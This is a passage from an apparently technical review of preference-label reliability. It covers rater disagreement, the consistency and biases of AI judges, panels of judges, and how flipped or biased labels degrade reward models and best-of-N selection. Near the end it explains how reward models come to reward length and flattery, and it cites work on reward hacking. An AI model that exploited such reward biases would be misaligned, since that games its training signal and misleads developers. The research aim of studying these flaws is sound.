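The standard explanation is that raters make independent errors around a common view. If so, the relevant reliability is the one between raters, which is 0.40 in the example above. Averaging five raters increases it to 0.77. With enough raters, even the persuasion data would be usable. Each pair of arguments received about 58 judgments, enough to increase reliability from 0.118 for one vote to 0.89 for the share of votes that each argument won.

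Others argue that much of the disagreement is a real difference between people. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced most disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to causes such as unclear requests and different tastes in style, not to mistakes. According to Wu's summary, preferences diverged for systematic reasons in more than 30% of examples. On this view, personal taste counts as signal, which raises the reliability in the example from 0.40 to 0.54. But averaging over other people no longer leads to the right answer for any one user. Asking a user once would give a correlation of 0.73 with that user's own lasting preference. Averaging the answers of five strangers would give 0.75, and no number of strangers could raise it above 0.86.

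A disagreement with an identifiable cause may still not last, though. When a request is unclear, two raters may guess differently about what the user meant, and each might guess differently the next day, which would make the disagreement momentary error. Zhang and colleagues' categories describe why labels differ, but measuring how much of the difference is stable would require repeated labels from the same raters.

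The most pessimistic explanation is that some labels don't record a preference at all. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same policy question more than once seemed to be answering at random. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One rater scored an identical exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a rater had changed their score for identical content by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them, and in 14 had made one up on the spot from whatever came to mind.

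Those 25 cases are 57% of the inconsistent ratings they examined, not of all ratings. They inferred the cause from the content, since nobody asked the raters why their scores had changed. Raters in PRISM often scored several models' replies side by side, so the same greeting could get a different score depending on the replies shown with it. Such instability wouldn't show that the raters had no preferences.

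A repeat rate alone can't show whether people have weak preferences in every comparison or firm preferences in only some. The 68% found after three days would result if people leaned toward one answer in every comparison and chose it 80% of the time. It would also result if they had firm preferences in 36% of comparisons and flipped a coin in the other 64%. The reliability of a single label is 0.36 in both cases. Asking again would help in the first case because repeated answers would reveal the lean. In the second, it would only produce more coin flips in most comparisons, so it would be better to find those comparisons and drop them. Someone would have to ask the same people many times to tell which case is closer to the truth. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a consistent lean is worth learning from, even if it is weak.

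They are more worried about answers that depend on wording, because wording can push many raters toward the same error. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various requests are, they found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version. Raters were better at ordering requests. In four other pairs, one request was clearly more harmful, and only 7.9% of responses rated the less harmful one higher by more than 15 points. Raters who give preference labels also compare items rather than score them, so the labels may suffer less from this problem than ratings do. However, if wording sways most raters in the same direction, it inflates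 measured reliability, as any shared bias does.

PluriHarms also provides the main evidence that inconsistency biases the results rather than just adding noise. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, which helps explain why removing the least consistent raters reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, and they argue that inattention can't explain all of it, because it persists among raters who pass attention checks. But the scale may explain some of the 13-point gap, because a rater who marks every request near 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than one who uses the whole range. If so, filtering by consistency would keep some raters who call everything harmful and remove some who draw distinctions, so the verdicts it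 reversed were not necessarily wrong.

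## How reliable are AI preference labels?

People rarely judge the same pair of responses twice, but a researcher can ask a language model the same question fifty times for very little money. These repeats show that some AI judges give nearly the same verdict every time and still have a strong systematic bias. A judge's agreement with itself is therefore a poor guide to its agreement with other judges or with people, so researchers have to measure all three.

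### Asking a model to judge

To get a preference label from a language model, a developer writes a prompt that contains the user's question, two responses and an instruction to choose the better one. The model replies A or B, or a tie if the prompt allows it. The developer can also show the model one response at a time and ask for a score, say from 1 to 10.

A language model normally picks each word or word fragment partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 1 the model draws according to its own probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most probable option. Even at 0, some verdicts change between runs, probably because of small numerical differences on the provider's servers.

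### Agreement with itself

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three AI judges three times each on the chatbot comparisons in MT-Bench. The most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of comparisons.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts matched its own majority verdict. Yagubyan's figures imply that two single runs agree less often, about 80% of the time, because either one can depart from the majority.

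*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges and repeated the comparisons for 16 of them. On MT-Bench, self-agreement averaged 0.94 and reached 0.99.

| Judge and release date | Study | Temperature | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, July 2024 | Haldar and Hockenmaier | Above 0 | alpha 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version), January 2025 | Haldar and Hockenmaier | Above 0 | alpha 0.51 |
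| Qwen3-32B, April 2025 | Haldar and Hockenmaier | Above 0 | alpha 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | Yagubyan | 1 | 87% match own majority |
| GPT-4.1-mini, April 2025 | Yagubyan | 1 | 86% match own majority |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | Norman and colleagues | 0 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 3 8B, April 2025 | Norman and colleagues | 0 | 0.99 |

Temperature probably explains much of the spread. When Yagubyan lowered it from 1 to 0, the share of verdicts that departed from the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The choice of responses matters too. Yagubyan deliberately used pairs of similar quality, and most of the inconsistency came from 15 of the 29 questions. On those, 23.6% of verdicts departed from the majority, compared with 2.9% on the other 14.

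### Why repeats do not reveal bias

The variance in a judge's scores comes from real differences in quality, the judge's lasting biases, and error that changes from run to run. Suppose these contribute 50%, 45% and 5%.

1. A second run reproduces the effects of quality and of the lasting biases. Only the momentary error changes, so the two runs correlate at 0.95.
2. Only half of the variance comes from quality, so the scores correlate with quality at √0.50, or 0.71.
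3. Averaging many runs removes the momentary error and brings self-agreement close to 1. The correlation with quality rises only to √(50/95), or 0.73.

Setting the temperature to 0 can help even less, because it makes the verdict repeatable without correcting it. Haldar and Hockenmaier also had their three judges check whether summaries were consistent with the source article. Qwen3-32B was 79.4% accurate in a single run with random sampling, 79.2% at temperature 0, and 80.6% when they took the majority verdict of three sampled runs. The other two judges showed the same pattern.

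Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair in both orders and found a clear and lasting bias. An unbiased judge that never declares ties would pick the response shown first half the time. The share was 19 percentage points away from half for Qwen 3 8B and 12.5 points away for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both judges agreed with themselves 99% of the time. If a judge never declares ties, a 19-point bias means that at least 38% of its verdicts depend on the order, because a pair with the same winner in both orders adds one win to each position. Any ties that Qwen 3 8B declared would lower that figure.

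Position bias is relatively easy to correct. If a developer randomizes the order of the two responses, neither benefits on average, and the bias becomes random error in the labels. Style bias is harder to remove because it favors the same response in either position. GPT-4o-mini chose answer A on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 questions, which Yagubyan interprets as position bias. But GPT-4o-mini had also written all the A answers, so it may have favored its own style.

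Some suspected biases may be small. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a response's relative length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, though they used only one prompt and warn against assuming the same result with other prompts.

### How many judges is a panel worth?

Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 questions (76%, kappa 0.51). Using fifty runs per question averages out most of the random variation between runs, so the remaining disagreement mainly reflects consistent differences between the models. Prompt wording also contributes, since an equivalent wording changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Because the sample is small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 88%.

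Differences between judges can be useful, because a panel of models can cancel out errors that its members don't share. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average, assumes that all errors are of this kind. If the errors of k judges each have variance v and correlate with one another at c, the error in their average has variance

v × (1 + (k − 1) × c) / k

With n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do as well as the panel:

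effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024 or 2025. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the effective number of votes was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

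When judges share errors, the Spearman-Brown formula can overstate how much of the variance in their average score comes from quality. Suppose half of the variance in each judge's scores comes from quality and half from error, with the errors correlated at 0.39. Any two judges' scores then correlate at 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.39, or about 0.70. With that correlation as the reliability of one judge, the formula gives 0.95 for the average of nine. This correctly predicts how closely another nine such judges would reproduce the average, but it includes their shared error as well as quality. Quality accounts for only 69% of the variance in the average, and adding more judges could not raise that share above 72%. Using quality's actual share of each judge's variance, 0.50, would still give 0.90, because the formula assumes that errors are independent.

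Kohli's results show a similar shortfall. If the nine judges had made independent errors, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Many of the items are hard for people too, but even on those where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

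The same nine models also judged pairs of chatbot responses, which is closer to preference labeling. Their errors had a correlation of 0.44, making the panel equivalent to about 2.0 independent judges. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge, though a developer would need correct labels to identify that judge.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a higher effective number for ten judges, made by giving two different prompts to each of five small open models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their errors correlated at 0.21, which gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. But a panel with a larger effective number isn't necessarily more accurate. On 400 of the same kind of comparisons, three leading models of 2026, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an error correlation of 0.56 and an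 effective number of only 1.4, yet their majority was right 93% of the time. The majority of the ten small judges was right on 60% of the same comparisons, counting ties as wrong, because each judge was much less accurate.

Some of the correlation between the leading models may come from errors in the reference labels. Suppose 3% of those labels are wrong, and three judges each err independently on 5% of comparisons. Each judge will appear to be about 92% accurate, as these models did, and their apparent errors will correlate at 0.33, because all three are usually marked wrong when the reference label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the reference labels barely change the correlation for the small judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect on it.

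The effective number can also rise while a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 20% of the reference labels, on pairs where position-biased judges strongly supported the response that the reversal made wrong. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority became less accurate.

### Agreement with people

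Norman and colleagues tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench. Excluding human ties, the judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time. Experts matched one another 81% of the time. Under the conversions used for human labels, a judge that always chose the answer the experts collectively favor would match a single expert only 86% to 89% of the time, so the best judges are close to the maximum for this test.

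Their kappas look much lower, at 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, explains only part of the gap. If three answers are equally common, 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.78. Most of the rest probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out and the kappas appear to include.

Newer models have improved much more at judging which answer is correct than at matching human preferences. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the correct response, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and 0.61 for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). On MT-Bench, which uses human preference labels, the same three models scored 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46. We would expect this pattern if noise in the human labels limits the MT-Bench scores.

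Comparing a judge with a pooled human label can make the judge look better than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of how well programmers' notes explain the reason for a code change. GPT-4 agreed with the median of six raters at an alpha of 0.75, while the raters agreed with one another at 0.69. But the median contains less random error than any single rating. When the paper compared each rater with the median of the other five, the raters scored 0.78. Three 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored 0.60 to 0.64.

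All three also fell below this human baseline on code summaries and code readability. They might do better if they compared responses instead of rating them, because alpha is lower when a judge is stricter than people, even if it ranks the items the same way.

AI judges seemed to outperform people on the summaries that raters disagreed on most. But when He et al. replaced the AI judge with a person, that person had a similar lead. Choosing items because a group of raters disagreed on them lowers that group's measured agreement, which makes anyone outside the group look better by comparison.

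All these results also depend on which people the researchers ask. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B, a model from September 2024, score 1,600 news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated the summaries on the same qualities. The model's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality, and with the crowdworkers' average at 0.03 to 0.07.

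Noise in the crowdworkers' ratings can't explain the difference, because their average had a reliability of about 0.83, and correcting a correlation of 0.04 for that much noise raises it only to about 0.044. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on the news article but hardly at all on which system had written the summary, while the system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings. The experts were therefore more useful for comparing systems. However, they had seen one another's scores before their second round of rating, so their ratings may be more consistent than independent ratings would have been. Narayanan does not claim that either group was right.

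### Statistics that describe the test instead of the judge

Some researchers have tried to assess AI judges without human labels by borrowing statistics from educational testing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that these statistics can depend more on the responses being judged than on the judge. In Zhu's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had written the answers to include or omit particular items, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong.

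KR-20 (Kuder and Richardson, 1937) measures whether answers that satisfy one item on a checklist also tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so even a perfect judge would have received a score that looks mediocre. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

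The other two statistics concern pass-or-fail decisions. With pass marks of four to seven items, the judge made the right decision 90% to 96% of the time.

- The dependability index compares how far true and observed scores lie from the pass mark. It gave the correct verdicts only 0.54 to 0.68, so it can't be read as the probability of a right decision.
- The Livingston-Lewis method estimates how often an answer would get the same result on a much longer checklist of the same kind. It gave the correct verdicts 0.75 to 0.85, because it counts the choice of these particular ten items as a source of error.

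Zhu's objection also applies to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), which adds typos, line breaks and synonyms to a judge's prompt and fits a model that separates the effect of the wording from the quality of each response. This measures something about the judge, but the paper also treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that the judge is unfit, and reliability would fall for any judge if the responses were more alike. Zhu recommends reporting such statistics alongside the values that correct verdicts would get, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of missing items and rejected 0.1% of those present, a leniency that none of the three statistics shows.

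### What agreement can stand for in optimization

Best-of-N sampling compares only answers to the same question, but many agreement figures pool answers to different questions. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 questions with four answers each. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores from an earlier evaluation. Most of the variance in both sets of scores was between questions, and the correlation among answers to the same question was only 0.27. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random choice.

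Five other judges, on 500 of the questions, showed the same gap:

| Judge and release date | Correlation overall | Correlation within a question | Share of possible best-of-4 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, April 2025 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, December 2024 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

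The last two columns nearly match. If scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution, the share of the possible gain equals the correlation within a question, so this correlation is a much better guide than the overall one to whether best-of-N is worth using. The developer also has to measure it on the kind of answers they will choose between. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each question, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the good answers apart.

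The format of a judge's verdict also affects its reliability. GPT-5 gave identical scores in about two thirds of comparisons between similar answers. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, its share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61%, on a set that included some easy pairs. In a stricter test with four answers, direct comparison did worse than scoring. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate at picking the verified run from a larger set than at scoring it against one flawed alternative. Some of that drop occurs simply because each additional alternative is another chance to make a mistake.

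Low self-agreement limits how well a judge can track quality, because its correlation with quality can't exceed the square root of its reliability across runs. High self-agreement shows only that more runs won't help much. Agreement with people on answers to the same question is more useful, provided those people want what the developer wants. It can predict the gain from mild selection, but it is weaker evidence about hard optimization, even before training shifts the responses toward the judge's biases. Best-of-64 takes 96% of its answers from the top 5% of scores. In a random sample of pairs, both answers come from that top 5% only once in 400 times, so a judge could be wrong about nearly all of those pairs with almost no effect on its agreement rate.

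## How much label noise survives in the reward model?

A reward model can rank responses more accurately than the people who labeled its training data, even if each pair received only one label, because random errors on different pairs largely cancel when the model learns from all the labels together. But if the errors favor the same kind of response across many pairs, the model learns them as if they were real preferences.

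### How errors on different pairs cancel

Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one answer that follows the user's instructions and one that ignores them, and each label has a 25% chance of being wrong. The answer that follows instructions will win about 750 times, give or take 14. A reward model fitted to these labels will learn that following instructions is better, and can then rank new pairs of this kind correctly nearly every time.

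Rare qualities benefit less. If only five pairs in the dataset depend on getting a unit conversion right, there is about a 10% chance that most of their labels favor the wrong answer. Reward models also make their own errors, which may be why Stiennon and colleagues' model did only about as well as a single labeler.

### What a flip rate costs

Learning theorists have studied this problem since 1988, when Angluin and Laird analyzed labels that are each reversed with the same probability e, independently of everything else. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains their central result. A model disagrees with a label either because the model is wrong and the label is right, or because the model is right and the label is flipped. Adding the two probabilities gives

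measured error = e + (1 − 2e) × true error

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, two reward models with true error rates of 10% and 20% will have measured error rates of 30% and 35%. The better model still looks better, but the gap has halved. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many. In general, if a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the number needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)².

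| Flip rate | Agreement between two raters | Reliability of one label | Labels needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 73% | 0.46 | 2.2 times |
| 25% | 63% | 0.25 | 4 times |
| 34% | 55% | 0.10 | 9.8 times |

The middle columns assume that all comparisons are equally hard. Under that assumption, the last column is 1 divided by the label's reliability, so halving the reliability doubles the number of labels needed. The three rows roughly match InstructGPT's labelers, Anthropic's early data and the least consistent of the recent human studies.

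Diochnos also gives a number of labels that is guaranteed to be enough. Suppose a developer has H candidate models, one of which is always right, and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. The chosen model's true error will be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labels is at least

2 × ln(2H/δ) / (ε² × (1 − 2e)²)

With a million candidates, a target error of 5% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 30,000 labels at a flip rate of 16%, 56,000 at 25% and 137,000 at 34%.

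Real reward models have continuously adjustable parameters, so nobody can list the candidates. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a method closer to practice, which trains a chatbot directly on preference labels without a separate reward model. The paper proves that the error of its noise-corrected version is at most of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2e), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. Keeping that bound constant again requires n to grow with 1/(1 − 2e)². The proof assumes a simplified model and a known flip rate.

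Every training method needs more labels as the labels get closer to coin flips. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) considers the task of telling apart two classifiers that disagree on a given share of cases. If that share is 10%, the paper's formula implies that any method can be wrong at least a quarter of the time with 23 labels at a flip rate of 34%, or with 249 labels at a flip rate of 45%.

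Labeling each pair several times and taking the majority doesn't avoid the need for extra labels either. According to *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019), the number of votes needed per item to get nearly all the majorities right also grows with 1/(1 − 2e)². The total number of labels is slightly higher than if every label had gone to a new item.

### Grading a reward model with imperfect labels

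Developers usually test a reward model on labels they set aside, which contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. Even a perfect model would score only 84% if 84% of the test labels were correct. Rearranging the formula for measured error gives the correction:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

A model that scores 70% against those labels is therefore right about 79% of the time, since (0.70 − 0.16) / 0.68 = 0.79.

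The correction assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels. Without that assumption, a score of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 54%, if the model repeats every mistake in the labels, to 86%, if it repeats none. They probably share some errors, because both tend to err on close pairs. Under the normal model used earlier for human labels, a 70% score and 73% agreement between raters imply a true accuracy of about 76%. A bias toward long answers shared by the labels and the reward model would lower it further.

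Noisy test labels also make differences between models look smaller. If a fraction e of the test labels are wrong, a one-point drop in true accuracy appears as a drop of 1 − 2e points, or about half a point when e is a quarter.

### Corrupting the labels on purpose

Wu, who ran the choice-blindness experiment described earlier, also measured how flipped labels affect a reward model. Wu made five versions of Anthropic's 2022 preference data, which has 160,800 training pairs, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the labels flipped at random. Wu trained two models on each version, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), and repeated the training five times for DeBERTa and three times for Gemma. Wu then tested every model on the same 8,552 pairs with unflipped labels.

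Accuracy changed little until the labels were nearly random. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels corrupted, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%, where the model was guessing. The reward margin, the average lead of the preferred response over the rejected one, fell much faster. Wu estimates that the margin halved at 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

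The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures differ. Suppose 95% of the original labels favor one kind of answer, which corresponds to a lead of 2.94. After 16% of labels are reversed at random, about 81% favor it and the best-fitting lead is 1.42. The lead halves, but the same answer still wins, so accuracy doesn't change. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, saw the same pattern in four other models and four datasets. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, but the predicted winner often stayed the same.

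If a model fitted the label frequencies exactly, its margin would halve at 25% corruption or less, so something else must explain why Gemma's halves at a higher level. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but the estimate comes from a curve fitted to five levels of corruption, with none between 30% and 50%. Results from Shen and colleagues don't support a simple effect of size. On Anthropic's data with 30% of labels flipped, a model with 350 million parameters kept 89% of its peak accuracy, while Llama 2 7B kept 79% and its chat version kept 93%. Keeping 79% is worse than it sounds, because a model with a peak accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing.

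A smaller margin does harm only when errors in the reward model's scores don't shrink along with it. Halving every score doesn't change which response best-of-N picks, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty β for drifting from the starting model, which a developer can undo by halving β.

Accuracy also understates the damage in Wu's experiment. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, so many of the test labels were already wrong. If the two groups were equally accurate and erred independently, then by the earlier conversions about a quarter of the labels or more were wrong. Wu's estimate of 10% to 15% for the original noise therefore seems too low. With a quarter of the test labels wrong, the 4.5-point drop in measured accuracy at 30%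 corruption corresponds to a true drop of about nine points.

Many rankings changed even when accuracy hardly did. At 10% corruption, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the uncorrupted model. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs went from matching the test label to contradicting it, and 5.2% went the other way. Retraining on the same labels would also have changed some rankings, so corruption may not explain all of these changes. A statistical comparison with the uncorrupted model detected 10% corruption in 64% of trials and 20% corruption in all of them, but a developer whose labels are noisy from the start has no uncorrupted model to compare with.

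The corrupted models also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30% corruption. Even the models trained at 50% corruption ranked responses partly by length, although their labels contained no information about which response people preferred. Random flips can't teach a model to favor longer responses, so this tendency probably came from the underlying model or the training process. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that noisy labels, together with neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts, lead reward models to overvalue length and style.

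### Randomizing labels that record strength

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a milder-sounding result for a different kind of label in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B reward models on comparisons with seven possible answers, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". They replaced some of the labels with random ones and tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark where the better response is known.

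| Labels randomized | Labels reversed | Labels turned into ties | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 53.2% |

The middle columns cover pairs that originally had a winner. A random choice among seven answers favors each side three times in seven, so randomizing half the labels reverses about 21% of them. Counting ties as half right and half wrong makes the effective flip rate 25%. The model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing, a moderate loss but larger than one might expect from half-random labels after this correction.

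Accuracy held up best on clear judgments. With half the labels randomized, it fell only from 89.7% to 87.8% on safety questions, but from 80.4% to 61.9% on reasoning. With 75% of labels randomized, reasoning accuracy was higher, at 72.4%, so individual figures can evidently vary by many points for reasons other than label noise.

Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels one step up or down the scale, with equal probability. Even when they did this to every label, accuracy was 84.6%, about the same as with no noise. They call this systematic noise, but its direction varied randomly from label to label. A single step can also turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. We can therefore infer little from this result about what happens when raters share a bias.

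### Choosing the best of 64 with a corrupted reward model

Wu also tested how well the corrupted reward models selected responses. Gemma-3n-E4B, a small language model from Google, wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. Wu used the uncorrupted reward model as the gold standard to score the selected responses.

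Choosing with the uncorrupted model raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero at 50%. Every model's proxy score kept rising with N, even at 50% corruption. Wu compares this to overoptimization, but describes the gain disappearing and mentions no corruption level at which the gold score fell as N grew.

The result at 50% is expected, because labels contain no information about quality when half of them are reversed at random, and choosing by a score unrelated to quality is the same as choosing at random. The test confirms that a rising proxy score is not evidence of improvement, but it provides little evidence about the flip rates likely to occur in practice.

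The choice of gold standard also limits the test. The gold model learned from the same Anthropic data, with all its original errors, and scored longer responses somewhat higher. A corrupted model that picked long responses could therefore have raised the gold score without choosing better answers. A separately trained gold model would make it easier to detect a real decline, as in the scaling experiments on overoptimization.

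### When the noise depends on the pair

So far the flips have been spread evenly, but real raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, give two examples. If a user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and one response moves it to 2 PM, nearly everyone will choose the other. If one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, raters may disagree because both are reasonable.

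Uneven noise can make a worse reward model look better. Suppose half the pairs concern facts, with a flip rate of 5%, and half concern emotional support, with a flip rate of 45%.

| Reward model | True error on facts | True error on emotional support | True error overall | Measured error overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 0% | 10% | 34% |
| Y | 0% | 40% | 20% | 27% |

Model X makes half as many mistakes as model Y, but its mistakes are on facts, where the labels are accurate enough to reveal them. Noise mostly hides model Y's mistakes on emotional support. A model with no mistakes would still have the lowest measured error, 25%, because each flip rate is below half. But if no such model is available, training will favor getting the consistently labeled pairs right at the expense of the others.

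In an extreme version, Wu reversed all the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, and separately on the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and DeBERTa then ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the uncorrupted model. Reversing the clear pairs changed the ranking of only 23% of test pairs, not much more than the 20% that changed when the same number of random pairs were reversed. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most of what a reward model learns.

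That explanation is incomplete. In Bradley-Terry training, each label adjusts the model in proportion to how improbable that label was under the model. A reversed label therefore causes a bigger adjustment on a pair with 95% odds than on an even pair, so from the formula alone we would expect reversing clear pairs to do more harm. The experiment also exaggerates human error on close pairs. It reverses all of their labels, which teaches the model a consistent but false ordering, while raters guessing at random would still get half of them right.

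An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made a reward model worse, and that reversing their labels improved it. The paper interprets those labels as mostly incorrect. If so, reversing them removed errors, whereas Wu's reversals apparently added them. If this explains the difference, a developer can't tell from a low margin alone whether a label is wrong or the pair is merely close.

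It is hard to estimate a separate flip rate for each pair, because a split vote can reflect either different tastes or mistakes. *CleanRM* notes that noisy labels alone generally can't reveal each pair's flip rate, and uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead assumes that the original preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that outside influences, such as distraction, then flip some of them. It also assumes that the probability of a flip depends on the content and on how the two responses compare.

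Software that looks for suspicious labels can miss consistent errors. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one such program on five public datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in Anthropic's data but only 6% in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model. Yet according to Wu, UltraFeedback once had a scoring bug that people found only by inspecting the data months after its release, and fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. The 6% may describe a corrected version, but a program that checks whether labels fit a pattern has no basis for flagging an error that is part of the pattern.

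A bias toward length can enter the reward model even when most labels are right. Suppose 90% of raters choose the better response when it is also the longer one, but only 60% do when it is shorter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these votes correspond to the better response leading by 2.20 points when it is longer and 0.41 when it is shorter. A reward model that adds separate scores for quality and length will match both leads by giving 1.30 points for being better and 0.90 for being longer. It still ranks all of these pairs correctly, so a test of accuracy on similar pairs would not reveal the bias.

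Suppose the reward model keeps adding points as responses get longer. If a worse answer is longer than the better one by twice the usual difference, it gains 1.80 points for length, while the better answer gains 1.30 for quality, so the worse answer scores higher. If flattery sways raters in the same way, the reward model will give points for that too.

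## Can random error alone make more optimization harmful?

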